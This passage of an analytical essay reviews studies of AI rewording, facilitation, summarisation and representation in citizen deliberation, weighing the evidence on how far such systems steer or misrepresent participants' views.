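Other evidence suggests that rewording can help people talk to each other. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,574 people for online conversations about gun regulation in the United States and matched each with someone who disagreed. In some pairs, GPT-3 occasionally intercepted one person's messages and offered three rewordings. One repeated the other person's point to show understanding, another acknowledged that people could legitimately disagree, and the third was simply more polite. The writer could send any of these, edit them, or keep the original.

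People accepted the assistant's rewordings about two-thirds of the time. Using the assistant in a conversation made people feel better understood and more willing to respect their opponents' right to disagree. The improvement was clearest for the partner of the person who had the assistant. Opinions on gun policy did not change systematically, as an organiser would want from a tool meant to improve a discussion without deciding its outcome.

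Argyle and colleagues tested whether the rewordings changed the subject of the messages and found no significant difference. But a message can still be about background checks while becoming more or less favourable to them, so this test can't show that the assistant preserved each writer's position. The accepted rewordings also contained more expressions of agreement than the originals. Polite phrases such as "I can see you care a lot about this issue" do no harm in a private chat, but a model summarising an assembly's transcript might treat some of them as concessions.

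The rewordings also contained more hedging, whereas the assistants in the UK study made writers seem more confident. The models and tasks differed, but a model asked to be courteous and a model asked to write a persuasive paragraph could plausibly distort the same opinion in opposite ways.

People who write with difficulty may gain the most from AI rewriting. A member who left school early, or who is writing in her third language, may have a good argument that others skip because of how it is worded. In another of the UK experiments, 802 readers played a game in which they could entrust up to 20 pence to the writer of a paragraph. They entrusted 1.56 pence more to writers who had used AI. If an assistant helps this member get the same hearing as a confident graduate, it promotes political equality, one of the three goals in Fishkin's trilemma.

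The same member is also the most likely to be misrepresented, because the assistants changed impressions more when the original writing was weaker. If she struggles to write in the assembly's language, she may also struggle to notice that "I worry about this" has become "I firmly oppose this". Banning assistance would leave her at the disadvantage she had without it, so she has the strongest claim to a tool that preserves her meaning.

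Her text also matters to other members because it may change their minds. In the last of the UK experiments, with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than human ones did. The difference was 2.87 points for the most distorted paragraphs and not significant for the least distorted. Röttger and colleagues infer that distortion itself makes the text more persuasive. But the AI distorts weak originals the most, so some of the difference may come from comparing its text with poorly written paragraphs.

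### What a member's approval is worth

Asking each member to approve the rewritten text should catch the worst errors, such as a reversal of her position, since writers do reject suggestions they disagree with. It is much less likely to catch a change in how strongly or confidently the text states her position.

Approval is evidence of faithfulness only if people approve faithful texts more often than unfaithful ones. The reranking experiment allows a rough test, because it produced one set of texts with less distortion of stance than the other:

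P(prefers AI text, given reranking) / P(prefers AI text, given no reranking) = 0.488 / 0.589 ≈ 0.83

The ratio is 0.83, so a writer's preference for a text is weak evidence that it came from the more distorting system. A ratio above one would have been evidence for the less distorting system, reranking. If the two systems had produced equal numbers of texts, about 45 per cent of the texts writers preferred would have come from reranking.

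The writers were choosing a text to explain their opinion to someone else, so they had good reason to value clarity as well as accuracy. They were also paid to write about propositions that the researchers had picked at random. Assembly members who have spent several weekends on one subject may read a draft more suspiciously. Still, the main results held when Röttger and colleagues excluded cases in which writers knew or cared little about the issue.

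In a document that sets an AI's values, how strongly people hold an opinion can matter as much as what the opinion is. If most participants lean towards caution on assisted dying but aren't sure, that is a reason for a cautious default in a document like OpenAI's Model Spec. But if AI rewrites all their contributions in the same confident prose, a developer could take them as support for a fixed rule of refusal, even though each participant approved the rewrite of her own words.

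## Does an AI that leads or prepares a discussion steer it?

An AI facilitator has less direct control over the result than a mediator such as the Habermas Machine, because it doesn't write the group's conclusion. But it can influence which ideas the group takes seriously by summarising, asking questions and choosing whom to prompt. In the charity experiment mentioned earlier, groups gave less to one charity when an AI led the discussion than when nobody did. That is a good reason to be wary of AI facilitators, although the cause is unclear.

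AI can also prepare people individually before they meet, or just manage the speaking order. The evidence on both is more reassuring, but little of it shows which way opinions moved.

### Dividing money between charities

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* describes two experiments that Google DeepMind researchers ran in November 2025 with 879 participants (846 individuals, as a few took part twice) in groups of three. Each group had three rounds of discussion about how to divide a donation budget between three charities, with different charities each round from a list of nine. In each round, members privately chose a split, discussed it for five minutes in a text chat, and privately chose again. The researchers then donated $7,200 according to the groups' choices, giving more weight to groups whose members agreed.

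The first experiment, with 204 people, compared three small, fast models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. Each had only a brief instruction to help the group agree on an exact split. The second, with 675 people, used only Gemini. Its groups had one round without a facilitator, one with a facilitator that mainly summarised, and one with a facilitator that watched for problems, such as a silent member or people agreeing without giving reasons, and usually responded with a question. The researchers told both facilitators to stay neutral and not to introduce ideas of their own.

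To measure consensus, the researchers used a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha and converted it to a score from 0 to 100:

α = 1 − (disagreement within the group / disagreement expected by chance)

score = 75α + 25

A group scores 100 for agreement if all its members chose the same split, and 25 if they agreed no more than chance would predict. During the discussion, the average score rose by 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summarising facilitator and 26.4 with the questioning one. These differences were not statistically significant. The facilitators had little room to increase agreement, because more than half the groups without one ended in complete agreement.

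The allocations the groups agreed on did change. The share members gave to the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with the questioning facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. A consensus score can't show this change, because three people can agree on 30 per cent as easily as on 35.

The researchers chose the number of participants to test for changes in consensus, and they describe their analysis of steering as exploratory. Nine charities and two facilitators gave 18 comparisons, of which about one would be expected to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. Both results for the Global Fund for Women had p-values below 0.001, so chance is an unlikely explanation for them.

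The p-values may be too low. Members of a group had just been trying to agree, so their three answers provide little more information than one. If the test counted them as independent, a p-value of 0.001 could rise to as much as 0.06 after correcting for this. The researchers also compared the final allocations rather than the changes from each person's first choice, so some of the gap could have existed before anyone spoke. The random order of the conditions makes a large initial gap unlikely, but comparing the changes would have been a better test.

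Neither experiment had a human facilitator. The researchers argue that nobody hires a professional for a five-minute chat. That is true of office meetings, but citizens' assemblies do use professional facilitators. A human who summarised and asked questions might have changed where the money went just as much as the AI did, but would have had time to lead only a few groups.

### How a neutral facilitator could move the money

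The researchers think this happened because facilitators repeated the splits people had proposed, which made unusual proposals seem more established than they were. In one transcript, a group had to divide money between two animal charities and a charity that houses orphans. One member proposed giving the orphans 20 per cent. Another proposed giving them nothing, but added that he could "definitely change". Gemini restated both proposals and asked whether the group was firm on supporting only animals. The member who had proposed 20 per cent then said he could also accept giving the orphans nothing. Gemini proposed that split, asked each remaining member to confirm it, and announced a unanimous decision.

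No single step in this exchange looks improper. Gemini even asked if anyone wanted to argue for a small share for the orphans. But the proposal to give them nothing came from someone who was openly undecided, and it became the default because the facilitator kept returning to it.

Participants also had a reason to accept whatever was proposed, since agreement gave their group more influence over the donations. Members of a real assembly usually have no such incentive, so a repeated proposal might affect them less.

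This mechanism doesn't fully explain the result for the Global Fund for Women. Repeating unusual proposals should raise a charity's share in some groups and lower it in others. It would lower the average share only if most of the unusual proposals were low, or if the model repeated low ones more often. The researchers say the summarising facilitator was especially likely to restate people's splits, yet the questioning facilitator was associated with the larger drop.

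Being asked for reasons may also have put this charity at a disadvantage. Its description said it advanced women's human rights by investing in women-led organisations, which is less concrete than free eye surgery or food for people in Sudan. In a group without a facilitator, one participant called the women's charity "too vague" and asked what the money was for. If a facilitator's questions led more people to think that way, those people changed their minds for a reason, and it would be odd to call the whole change steering.

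The experiment can't separate these explanations or measure *D*, because it compared discussions with and without a facilitator and didn't vary the facilitator's leaning.

A facilitator can influence the outcome more openly if its instructions allow it. In the first experiment, GPT-5 mini opened one discussion by offering three ready-made splits, including one labelled "urgent need" that gave half the money to aid for Sudan. A participant chose that split by replying only "option b", and the model averaged it with the proposals other members had written themselves. In an assembly on assisted dying, a facilitator could similarly offer three rules for an AI assistant and label one "safest".

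### Feeling included

Participants preferred the rounds with a facilitator, and many of those who did wrote that the facilitator had made sure everyone was heard. But the facilitators did not make participation more equal. The variance in the number of messages each member sent, which the researchers used to measure inequality, was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summarising one and 2.14 with the questioning one. The researchers call this mismatch between perceived and measured participation an "illusion of inclusion".

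"Illusion" may be too strong a word, because a quiet member who makes one good point can be better included if a facilitator brings the group back to it, even if she never sends another message. To test for this, the researchers would need to measure how often the group took up each member's ideas.

The evidence that people felt more included is also mixed. It comes from their written explanations of which round they preferred. When participants rated after each round whether they had felt heard and understood, their ratings averaged 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either kind. The researchers also write that participants trusted the process more with a facilitator, but their questionnaires had no question about trust.

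In the first experiment, GPT-5 mini as facilitator wrote an average of 579 words in each five-minute discussion, while the three participants together wrote about 100. Claude wrote 226 words and its groups sent slightly more messages, but participants liked it least. The questioning facilitator in the second experiment wrote only 120 words per discussion but was the one associated with the 5.5-point drop, so an organiser can't assume that a brief facilitator has little influence.

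Organisers who choose a facilitator by asking members which one they liked may therefore choose one that dominates the conversation. The members who cared most about the allocations were the least likely to prefer having no facilitator. In a real assembly, the people who care most about the result might be the most eager to have an AI facilitator.

### A chatbot that prepares people to talk

An alternative is to use AI only before the discussion. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Everyone read a neutral briefing on one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by the police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters. Some participants then spent seven minutes talking to a chatbot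 about their own view. Others spent the time answering similar reflective questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The groups then discussed the policy for ten minutes without AI.

The researchers told the chatbot to help people explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. They also told it to keep its replies to two or three sentences and not to argue for a side, praise or criticise anyone's position, or try to make anyone's position less extreme. It mostly asked questions but could also raise an opposing consideration itself.

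Li and colleagues scored the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, which rates messages on features such as the reasons given, respect for counterarguments and attempts to find agreement. On average, groups that had used the chatbot scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than those that had watched the video (*d* = 0.31), and about 62 per cent of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. Written reflection made no detectable difference compared with the video, so the benefit didn't come just from having time to think.

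The improvement came mostly from groups whose members disagreed at the start (*d* = 0.38). The chatbot made almost no difference in groups without opposing views. This is encouraging because deliberation needs the most help when people disagree.

Even a neutral-sounding question can direct someone's attention. One participant supported the Medicaid work requirement because he thought people who receive help should contribute to society. He also said that good health leads to wealth. The chatbot asked how his principle fitted with the fact that people may need to be healthy before they can work. He called the problem "circular", later told his group that the policy might unfairly hurt people with health problems, and ended up slightly less favourable to it.

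This is arguably what good preparation should do, as the participant had found a real difficulty in his own reasoning. But the chatbot could have asked how the state should treat someone who could work but refused. Either question would have followed the instruction to stay neutral. If training makes a chatbot ask one kind of question more often, thousands of people could examine the weaknesses of one position and not the other.

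### Why equal movement can hide different directions

Li and colleagues checked whether the chatbot changed people's opinions more than the other activities did. On a seven-point scale, opinions moved by an average of 0.73 points from start to finish among people who used the chatbot, 0.76 among those who reflected in writing, and 0.79 among those who watched the video. The researchers take the similarity as a sign that the chatbot did not systematically steer anyone.

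These averages ignore direction. If *b* is a person's opinion at the start and *a* her opinion at the end, the amount of movement *M* and the change in the group's average position *S* are:

*M* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)

Suppose ten people discuss whether an AI assistant should refuse to talk about assisted dying, and each moves by one point. If five move towards refusal and five move away from it, *M* is 1 and *S* is 0. If a slanted chatbot gets all ten to move towards refusal, *M* is still 1 but *S* rises to 1, so only *S* shows that the chatbot has changed the result.

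Li and colleagues also report that the direction of opinion change did not differ between the three conditions, which is much better evidence about steering than the equal totals. People in all three tended to move against facial recognition (by 0.34 points) and against the Medicaid requirement (by 0.33), while opinion on broadcasting stayed about the same. But the paper gives no separate figures for each condition, so readers can't tell how large a difference the test could have missed.

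A rough calculation suggests it could have missed quite a lot. About 130 people discussed each policy in each condition. If their individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, which is a guess, the margin of error on the difference between two conditions would be:

1.96 × 1.1 × √(2/130) ≈ 0.27

The chatbot could therefore have shifted opinion on one policy by a quarter of a point without the test detecting it. That is nearly as much as opinion on facial recognition shifted in total.

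The timing of the changes did differ. People who used the chatbot moved by 0.42 points while preparing and 0.55 during the discussion, compared with 0.24 and 0.70 for those who watched the video. Chatbot users therefore made a larger share of their change before any other citizen could respond to them. Li and colleagues suggest that they had already done part of the deliberation in their own heads, which may be true, but they did it in conversation with a language model.

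Participants generally rated the chatbot as neutral. This is weak evidence that it was, since most people in the earlier writing experiments didn't notice that researchers had deliberately slanted their assistant. Li and colleagues warn that even a carefully designed chatbot could steer opinion unintentionally.

### The judge of quality

The same model, gemma-4-31b-it, ran the reflective conversations and later scored the group discussions. Participants wrote the messages it scored, but the chatbot might have taught them to write in a way that this model rates highly. For instance, if it encouraged them to mention an opposing view before giving their own, then scored that phrasing too generously, the scores would rise even if the discussions were no better, which is a general problem with using AI as a judge.

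The researchers checked the scores in two ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored every message again, and its average scores for the groups correlated strongly with Gemma's (*r* = 0.88). That makes it less likely that the scores reflect a quirk of one model, though Google developed both models and they may share some biases. People also scored a sample of 108 messages, with three raters per message, and their combined ratings correlated with Gemma's at *r* = 0.70.

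That is respectable agreement for such a subjective task, but it varied between features. It was good on how well people justified their views (0.74) and almost absent on respect for the groups a policy affects (0.05), partly because most messages got the same score on respect for groups, which left little variation to correlate. Li and colleagues say this feature was one of three that drove the improvement where members disagreed, but the human ratings can't confirm that part of the improvement.

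More importantly, the human check tested whether people and Gemma tended to rank messages similarly, not whether people saw an improvement in the chatbot groups. With only 36 messages from each condition, it was too small to test for an improvement. Human raters could settle this by scoring a few hundred whole discussions without knowing which groups had used the chatbot.

### Software that only manages the conversation

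Some online forums use automation that contributes much less to the discussion. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, describe the platform they developed at Stanford, originally for deliberative polls. Over 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025. Groups of ideally eight to 15 people talk by video, and the software manages the speaker queue and the agenda. The software has no name or personality, because the developers want the group to feel responsible for its own conversation.

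The software can also privately encourage a quiet participant to speak. Some of these nudges suggest the argument the group has discussed least. In an assembly on assisted dying, it might message a silent member that nobody has yet mentioned patients who live alone. This could correct a one-sided discussion, but it gives the software some influence over content, and the other members don't see the suggestion. If the software works from an incomplete list of arguments, it can't suggest the missing ones.

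The best evidence on this kind of moderation comes from a Finnish trial by Grönlund and colleagues (2024), which Gelauff and colleagues summarise. The trial randomly assigned people to meet with a human moderator, either in person or by video, or to use the Stanford platform without one. Opinions shifted similarly in all three groups. A later audio-only trial in Nepal mostly found the same.

Unlike the charity experiment, the Finnish trial compared automation with human moderators, the choice that assembly organisers face. Opinions shifted similarly under both, which suggests that replacing the moderator with a queue and a few nudges doesn't change what people conclude. But Gelauff and colleagues give no figures for the shifts, both trials were still under review, and the result is weak evidence about the effect of a language model that summarises and asks questions.

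Less intrusive software also does less of a facilitator's job. Demos, a British think tank, tried a simple version in the London borough of Camden, where 41 randomly selected residents discussed adult social care over three online sessions. Some discussions had a trained facilitator. In others, residents ran the conversation themselves and the software prompted anyone who hadn't spoken. According to Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, between 83 and 93 per cent of participants felt able to share their ideas in the sessions that used self-facilitation.

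The Demos facilitator who listened in was less satisfied. Some groups initially sat in silence, and one participant said that two nervous members "hardly said a word". Several people found 10 to 15 minutes too long, although conversations rarely dry up that quickly with a trained facilitator. Demos concludes that it is still unclear whether groups can do without human facilitators, and wants software that prompts people more cleverly.

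Organisers therefore face a trade-off. Telling someone only that they haven't spoken yet can hardly slant a discussion, but it may not get a nervous person talking. A prompt that responds to what people have said would probably work better, but it would give the model more opportunity to influence them. Demos did not measure whether either kind of facilitation affected the residents' conclusions.

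### If the facilitator tried to persuade

All of these systems were supposed to be neutral. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) suggests what a model could do if it were not. Researchers told AI systems to argue for particular British policies in one-to-one text conversations, and people rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and researched them in advance, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat on an unrelated topic. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, in conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes.

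The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. It averaged 294 words per reply, against the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable factual claims in each conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Those debaters still shifted people's views by 9.7 points, so a persuasive facilitator limited to short replies could still influence participants.

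Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about elections many months away, but an assembly usually votes within hours or days of its discussions.

The AI in this experiment was told to persuade people and chose its facts for that purpose, and nobody else was present to disagree, so these figures don't estimate the effect of a neutral facilitator. If a facilitator were told to stay neutral, any slant in its questions or summaries would be unintentional and probably much weaker, and other members could object to it.

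However, the difference depends on the AI's instructions, which members normally can't see. A private chatbot that prepares people for a discussion is the easiest to turn into a persuader, because it already talks to each person alone, as the persuasive AI did. An organiser or developer could make the change by rewriting a page of text.

Discussion among an assembly's members might not undo a chatbot's earlier influence on their opinions. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, talking to people on the same side made opinions more extreme, while talking in a mixed group did not. If a chatbot had moved most members to one side before they met, more of their tables would be one-sided, and the discussion could push them further that way.

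## Whose views are lost when AI summarises or stands in for participants?

Suppose 1,000 people each write 50 words about how an AI assistant should behave, and the organisers want a 500-word summary. About 99 per cent of the text has to go, so whoever writes the summary decides how much weight each opinion gets. A view that 30 people hold could get 3 per cent of the space to match its share of participants, more because nobody else had thought of it, or none because it is hard to explain in a sentence. Each choice is defensible, but people who read only the summary can't tell which one the writer made.

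Summaries written by language models slightly but consistently underrepresent minority views. Much more can be lost when models answer on people's behalf, because there may be no original contribution to compare the answer with.

### Opinions that summaries miss

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* introduced a dataset called DeliberationBank to measure what summaries leave out. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions about subjects such as tariffs, refugees and tipping. Five models summarised these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated one summary on several criteria, including how well it reflected that opinion. The researchers used these ratings to train a small judge model, which scored summaries by 18 language models from 0 to 1.

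For each of two questions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions and identified minorities in two ways. They asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. They also used software to flag the 10% of tariff opinions least like others with the same stance, and did something similar by topic for the question about AI. The table shows how much worse the summaries represented each minority than everyone else.

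| Minority | Tariff policy | How AI has changed your life |
|---|---|---|
| People who felt outnumbered | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| People with unusual opinions | 0.03 | 0.04 |

These gaps look tiny partly because of the units. One point on the raters' five-point scale equals 0.125 here, so a gap of 0.08 is nearly two-thirds of a point. Across all ten original questions, the average gap was 0.036 for unusual opinions, or about 0.3 points, and 0.001 for opinions picked at random. The gap for unusual opinions was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model, so switching models would hardly have helped.

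The two minorities, people who felt outnumbered and people with unusual opinions, overlapped by only about 9 per cent. One person who felt outnumbered was unsure about tariffs and wanted more data, which is a common view. Another person, who did not feel outnumbered, had the unusual opinion that tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race. The researchers suggest that summaries miss hesitant people because those people write less clearly or confidently, and miss unusual opinions because models concentrate on the dominant patterns.

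Some of this loss is unavoidable. Another unusual opinion came from someone who uses AI to help ferment kombucha, and a summary of 1,000 opinions can reasonably leave that out. But a check on an AI's values may depend on a rare experience. Only one member of an assembly might have asked a chatbot about assisted dying while nursing a dying parent, and her account of its refusal could matter more than 50 general remarks about caution. The gap is harder to excuse for people who felt outnumbered, because their opinions were often ordinary. Leaving out their doubts also makes the public seem more certain than it is.

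The exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain because the judge model's scores for representativeness correlated only moderately with people's (*r* = 0.50). Scores from a judge this imprecise are usually too close to the average, so human ratings might have shown larger gaps. The judge could also have scored unusual opinions too low because its training data included few like them.

### Speaking order, language and party

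Summaries can also favour people for reasons unrelated to how common their views are. The DeliberationBank researchers tested whether a comment's place in the input affected how well two of the models represented it, and found no meaningful pattern, although their introduction lists "order bias" among the findings. But in parliamentary debates, the order mattered a great deal.

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. A sixth model then extracted what each summary reported about each speaker, and software compared this with the original speech. Three human experts judged a sample of these extractions to be 96 per cent accurate.

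They checked each speaker separately because standard measures can miss serious errors. In an invented debate about buying doughnuts, a standard similarity measure gave 0.72 to a summary that swapped two speakers' opinions, but only 0.62 to a fair paraphrase. Scoring each speaker separately gave the swapped version 0.50 and the paraphrase 0.56.

Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 represented early speakers best, while the smaller models Gemma 3 and Phi-4 favoured late speakers and left out many in the middle. GPT-5 was the least biased by a speaker's position in the debate. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change this bias.

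The findings on order may differ partly because summaries in the parliamentary study had to attribute points to named speakers. If the 400th comment in a consultation repeats the tenth, a summary that includes the tenth covers both. But constituents who want to know what their member of parliament said need the summary to include her points, even if an earlier speaker made the same ones.

Hierarchical summarising largely fixed the problem. The model first summarised each speech separately, using a fixed template for issues, positions, arguments and proposals. It then combined the entries of each type across speeches and wrote the final summary from these. This meant the model processed every speech individually once, wherever it came in the debate. This is encouraging for an assembly, where the order of the tables in a transcript is usually arbitrary.

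The repair did not remove the differences between parties. The Claude models' summaries included more of what left-of-centre speakers had said. Phi-4's had a similar slant, but Cunningham and colleagues could detect it only after hierarchical summarising had reduced the number of speakers the model left out. The slant came mostly from omitting more of what other parties had said, and the summaries didn't misreport those parties more often. A reader could therefore confirm that every sentence in a summary was true and still get a slanted picture of the debate.

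This is worse for independence than the effect of speaking order, where a model drops whoever speaks in the middle, more or less regardless of their opinions. If a model drops more from one side, its omissions could line up with its own leaning.

Speakers of less widely used languages were also represented less well, even when the model worked from the Parliament's official English translations. The translations may have lost some of the meaning, or the software that compared texts across languages may be less reliable for those languages. Hierarchical summarising did not reliably help these speakers either.

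### Several statements in place of one

Organisers could publish a slate of statements, with one for each sizeable group, instead of condensing everyone's views into one text. The Habermas Machine gave minorities a roughly proportionate share of a single text on average. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to guarantee stronger representation through such a slate.

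Suppose the imaginary assembly of 100 people will publish five statements on how an AI assistant should respond to questions about assisted dying. Each statement represents 20 people, so any 20 who agree with one another are entitled to one. If 45 members want the assistant to refuse, 33 want it to answer only when asked, and 22 want it to discuss the subject freely, a one-paragraph summary might report that members leaned towards caution and leave out the view of the 22.

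The method builds the slate one statement at a time. It looks for the statement and group of 20 people for which the least satisfied person in the group is as satisfied as possible. It then adds the statement to the slate, sets those 20 people aside and repeats. Here it would probably produce two statements in favour of refusing, one in favour of answering when asked and one in favour of free discussion. That leaves 20 people from all three camps for the fifth statement, which will represent some of them badly.

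To state the guarantee exactly, let *u*ᵢ(*s*) be member *i*'s rating of statement *s*, and let *m*(*i*) be the statement that the method assigns to her. With *n* people and *k* statements, a slate is unfair if there is a group of at least *n*/*k* people, a possible statement *s* and a rating *θ* such that, for every member of the group:

*u*ᵢ(*s*) ≥ *θ* > *u*ᵢ(*m*(*i*))

For example, 20 people could all have been assigned a statement they rate at least 5 out of 6, but each was assigned one they rate lower.

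To prove this, suppose such a group exists, and consider the first time the method sets aside one of the group's members. Until then the whole group was available, so the method could have chosen *s* and satisfied 20 people to at least *θ*. Since the method always makes the least satisfied person as satisfied as possible, its actual choice must have given everyone it set aside then at least *θ*. That includes the group's member, so the method did not ignore the group.

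The guarantee holds as long as even one member of the group gets a good enough statement, and it doesn't protect a group of 19. But it covers every statement anyone could write, including ones nobody has proposed. This would help with the risk that the Habermas Machine's drafting model never writes the compromise most people would accept.

The number of statements each view gets matters too. A follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), warns that a slate with one statement for an opinion and one against can be highly misleading if far more people hold one view than the other. Under the balanced rule, if 80 of 100 people agreed with a policy and 20 disagreed, four of the five statements would support it and one would oppose it.

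### The predictions behind the guarantee

Nobody can ask 100 people to rate every possible statement, so a language model predicts their ratings. The proof assumes that these predictions are perfect. If they are wrong, the slate is fair according to the predicted ratings but may not be fair to the actual participants.

Fish and colleagues tested the predictions with 100 Americans who had described their views on abortion and rated five example statements. GPT-4o read each person's description and four of their ratings, then predicted the fifth. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two real ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7 per cent of the time.

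Fish and colleagues describe a 2023 position paper by Small and colleagues that discusses predicting people's votes in Polis and using language models to summarise and moderate its conversations. According to Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, such work also raised concerns about misrepresentation and about concentrating too much power over how to interpret the public's input. Ravi and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to predict how 90 interviewees would vote on two policies, and it was right 82 per cent of the time. This was a fairly easy test, because the interviews had covered the same two subjects.

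Accuracy of this kind may not be enough for a small group. If the model recognised only 82 per cent of the 22 members who want free discussion, it would find 18 of them, and the group would no longer qualify for a statement. Random errors would also wrongly add some people from other camps, which might offset the loss. But a model that leans towards caution might consistently underestimate support for free discussion, and an average accuracy score wouldn't reveal that.

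The model also has to write the statements. Fish and colleagues found that it struggled to pick out people who could agree with one another, so they used a separate clustering method for that. They also had the model summarise each of the 100 participants' answers before drafting any statements, so this alternative to summarising still relies on summaries.

Their results with real people were still good. They produced five statements from the opinions of the 100 participants and showed them to 100 new people. They matched each new person to one statement, with equal numbers for each, and 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Only one said it did less than "well". Because these people rated the statements themselves, the result doesn't depend on the model's predictions of their views. However, Americans have argued about abortion for decades, and GPT-4o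 was presumably trained on many versions of each position. It may be worse at expressing opinions about how an AI should behave, because people have written much less about that.

The method may also be hard to scale. Fish and colleagues' proofs imply that, with 100 people and five statements, no method can give the guarantee if the model can consider only 16 people's opinions at a time. For larger populations, a random sample is enough if opinions follow some structure, such as running from conservative to liberal on a few issues. The sample size doesn't depend on the population size, but the bound they prove for it grows with the fourth power of the number of statements.

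### Models that speak for absent people

A model that can predict how someone would rate a statement could also write that person's contributions. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) defines a good representative as one that leads the group to an outcome worth as much to the people it represents as the one they would have reached themselves, even if it doesn't write what they would have written.

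The researchers tested the idea with data from 2,290 participants in the Habermas Machine research. They trained models to write each participant's critique of the machine's draft statement, using the draft and the participant's opinion. The machine then revised its draft using the models' critiques in place of those from one person or the whole group. With the trained models, predicted agreement with the revised statement fell little or not at all.

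These are only predictions, because no participant judged the revised statements. An example from the paper also shows how a representative can leave out a participant's objection. One participant accepted a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger of the two trained models produced a response that included this worry. The smaller one's response only agreed with the draft, describing it as capturing "the nuances of the issue well".

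Defining a good representative by the outcome it produces can also hide its failures. Jarrett and colleagues observed that the Habermas Machine disregarded critiques that were unlike the others. If the machine would have ignored a member's objection anyway, a representative that never raises it still counts as faithful, because the outcome is the same. Jarrett and colleagues say their models are meant to help design deliberations by simulating them, and they do not advocate using the models to replace people in real decisions.

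*Habermolt* uses 159 AI representatives in place of people on a public platform. Each one interviews its user and keeps notes about her. It then checks for new deliberations at intervals she sets and joins those where it judges its notes good enough to represent her. It can do both without telling her at the time.

Representatives wrote more similar opinions when they worked from their notes than when they interviewed the user about the subject first. On a measure of similarity where 1 means identical, pairs of opinions in the same deliberation averaged 0.745 without an interview and 0.649 with one. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from representatives that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar (0.747). Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive either.

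Only 33 of the opinions came after an interview on the subject, and the users who gave those interviews may already have had more varied views. Still, the pattern fits the suspicion that a representative with little relevant information gives the opinion its model would give anyway.

Users can correct what their representative has said, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through a representative hosted by the platform had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Once a week, the platform emails each user about the action most likely to have misrepresented her, which a language model picks by comparing her representative's actions with her stored notes. If the notes are wrong, the model won't flag an action that repeats the mistake. Correcting the notes also doesn't change what her representative has already said in other deliberations.

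### When the whole group consists of models

If models write everyone's contributions, the discussion becomes a simulation. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) compares such simulations with 100 real discussions of a logic puzzle, in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule about the letters and numbers on them. Shao gave each participant's initial answer to a model, had the models discuss the puzzle in groups matching the real ones, and measured how often the real and simulated groups ended in complete agreement.

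Some of the human participants never spoke, which made agreement among people look rarer. Among the 45 groups where everyone took part, 51.1 per cent of the human groups agreed completely, compared with 85.2 per cent of the simulated groups when the model, DeepSeek's v4-flash, ran in chat mode and 95.6 per cent when it ran in reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, but another way of allowing for silent participants gave almost the same gaps.

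When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with ordinary words, 98.7 per cent of the simulated groups in reasoning mode still agreed, but 74 per cent of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. An organiser who took their unanimity as a sign of a sound conclusion would usually have been mistaken.

Shao also ran the original puzzle with the models unable to see one another's messages. In chat mode, agreement fell from 87 to 31 per cent, so most of it had depended on discussion. In reasoning mode, it fell only from 100 to 91 per cent, even though the models had started from different people's answers. They were right in this case, but copies of a model that share a mistaken value could also reach the same wrong verdict without discussion.

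A puzzle with a correct answer is a poor substitute for a question about values, but Shao also simulated a classroom discussion on the ethics of using AI in hiring, with 20 people in five groups. There, the models stuck to their assigned opinions more than the people did. Five groups are too few to draw conclusions from, but the reversal means an organiser can't correct a simulated assembly by subtracting 34 points from its rate of agreement.

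### What remains of the members' views

A representative can convey only what someone has told it. Let *V* be a member's view on a new question, *N* the notes a system holds about her, and *R* the answer her representative gives. If the representative learns about her only from the notes, a standard result in information theory says:

*I*(*V*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*V*; *N*)

Here *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A better model can make fuller use of the notes, but it can't recover an opinion that they don't contain or imply. In one of *Habermolt*'s illustrations, a representative interviews its user about bananas and blueberries, an interview that would reveal almost nothing about her view on assisted dying.

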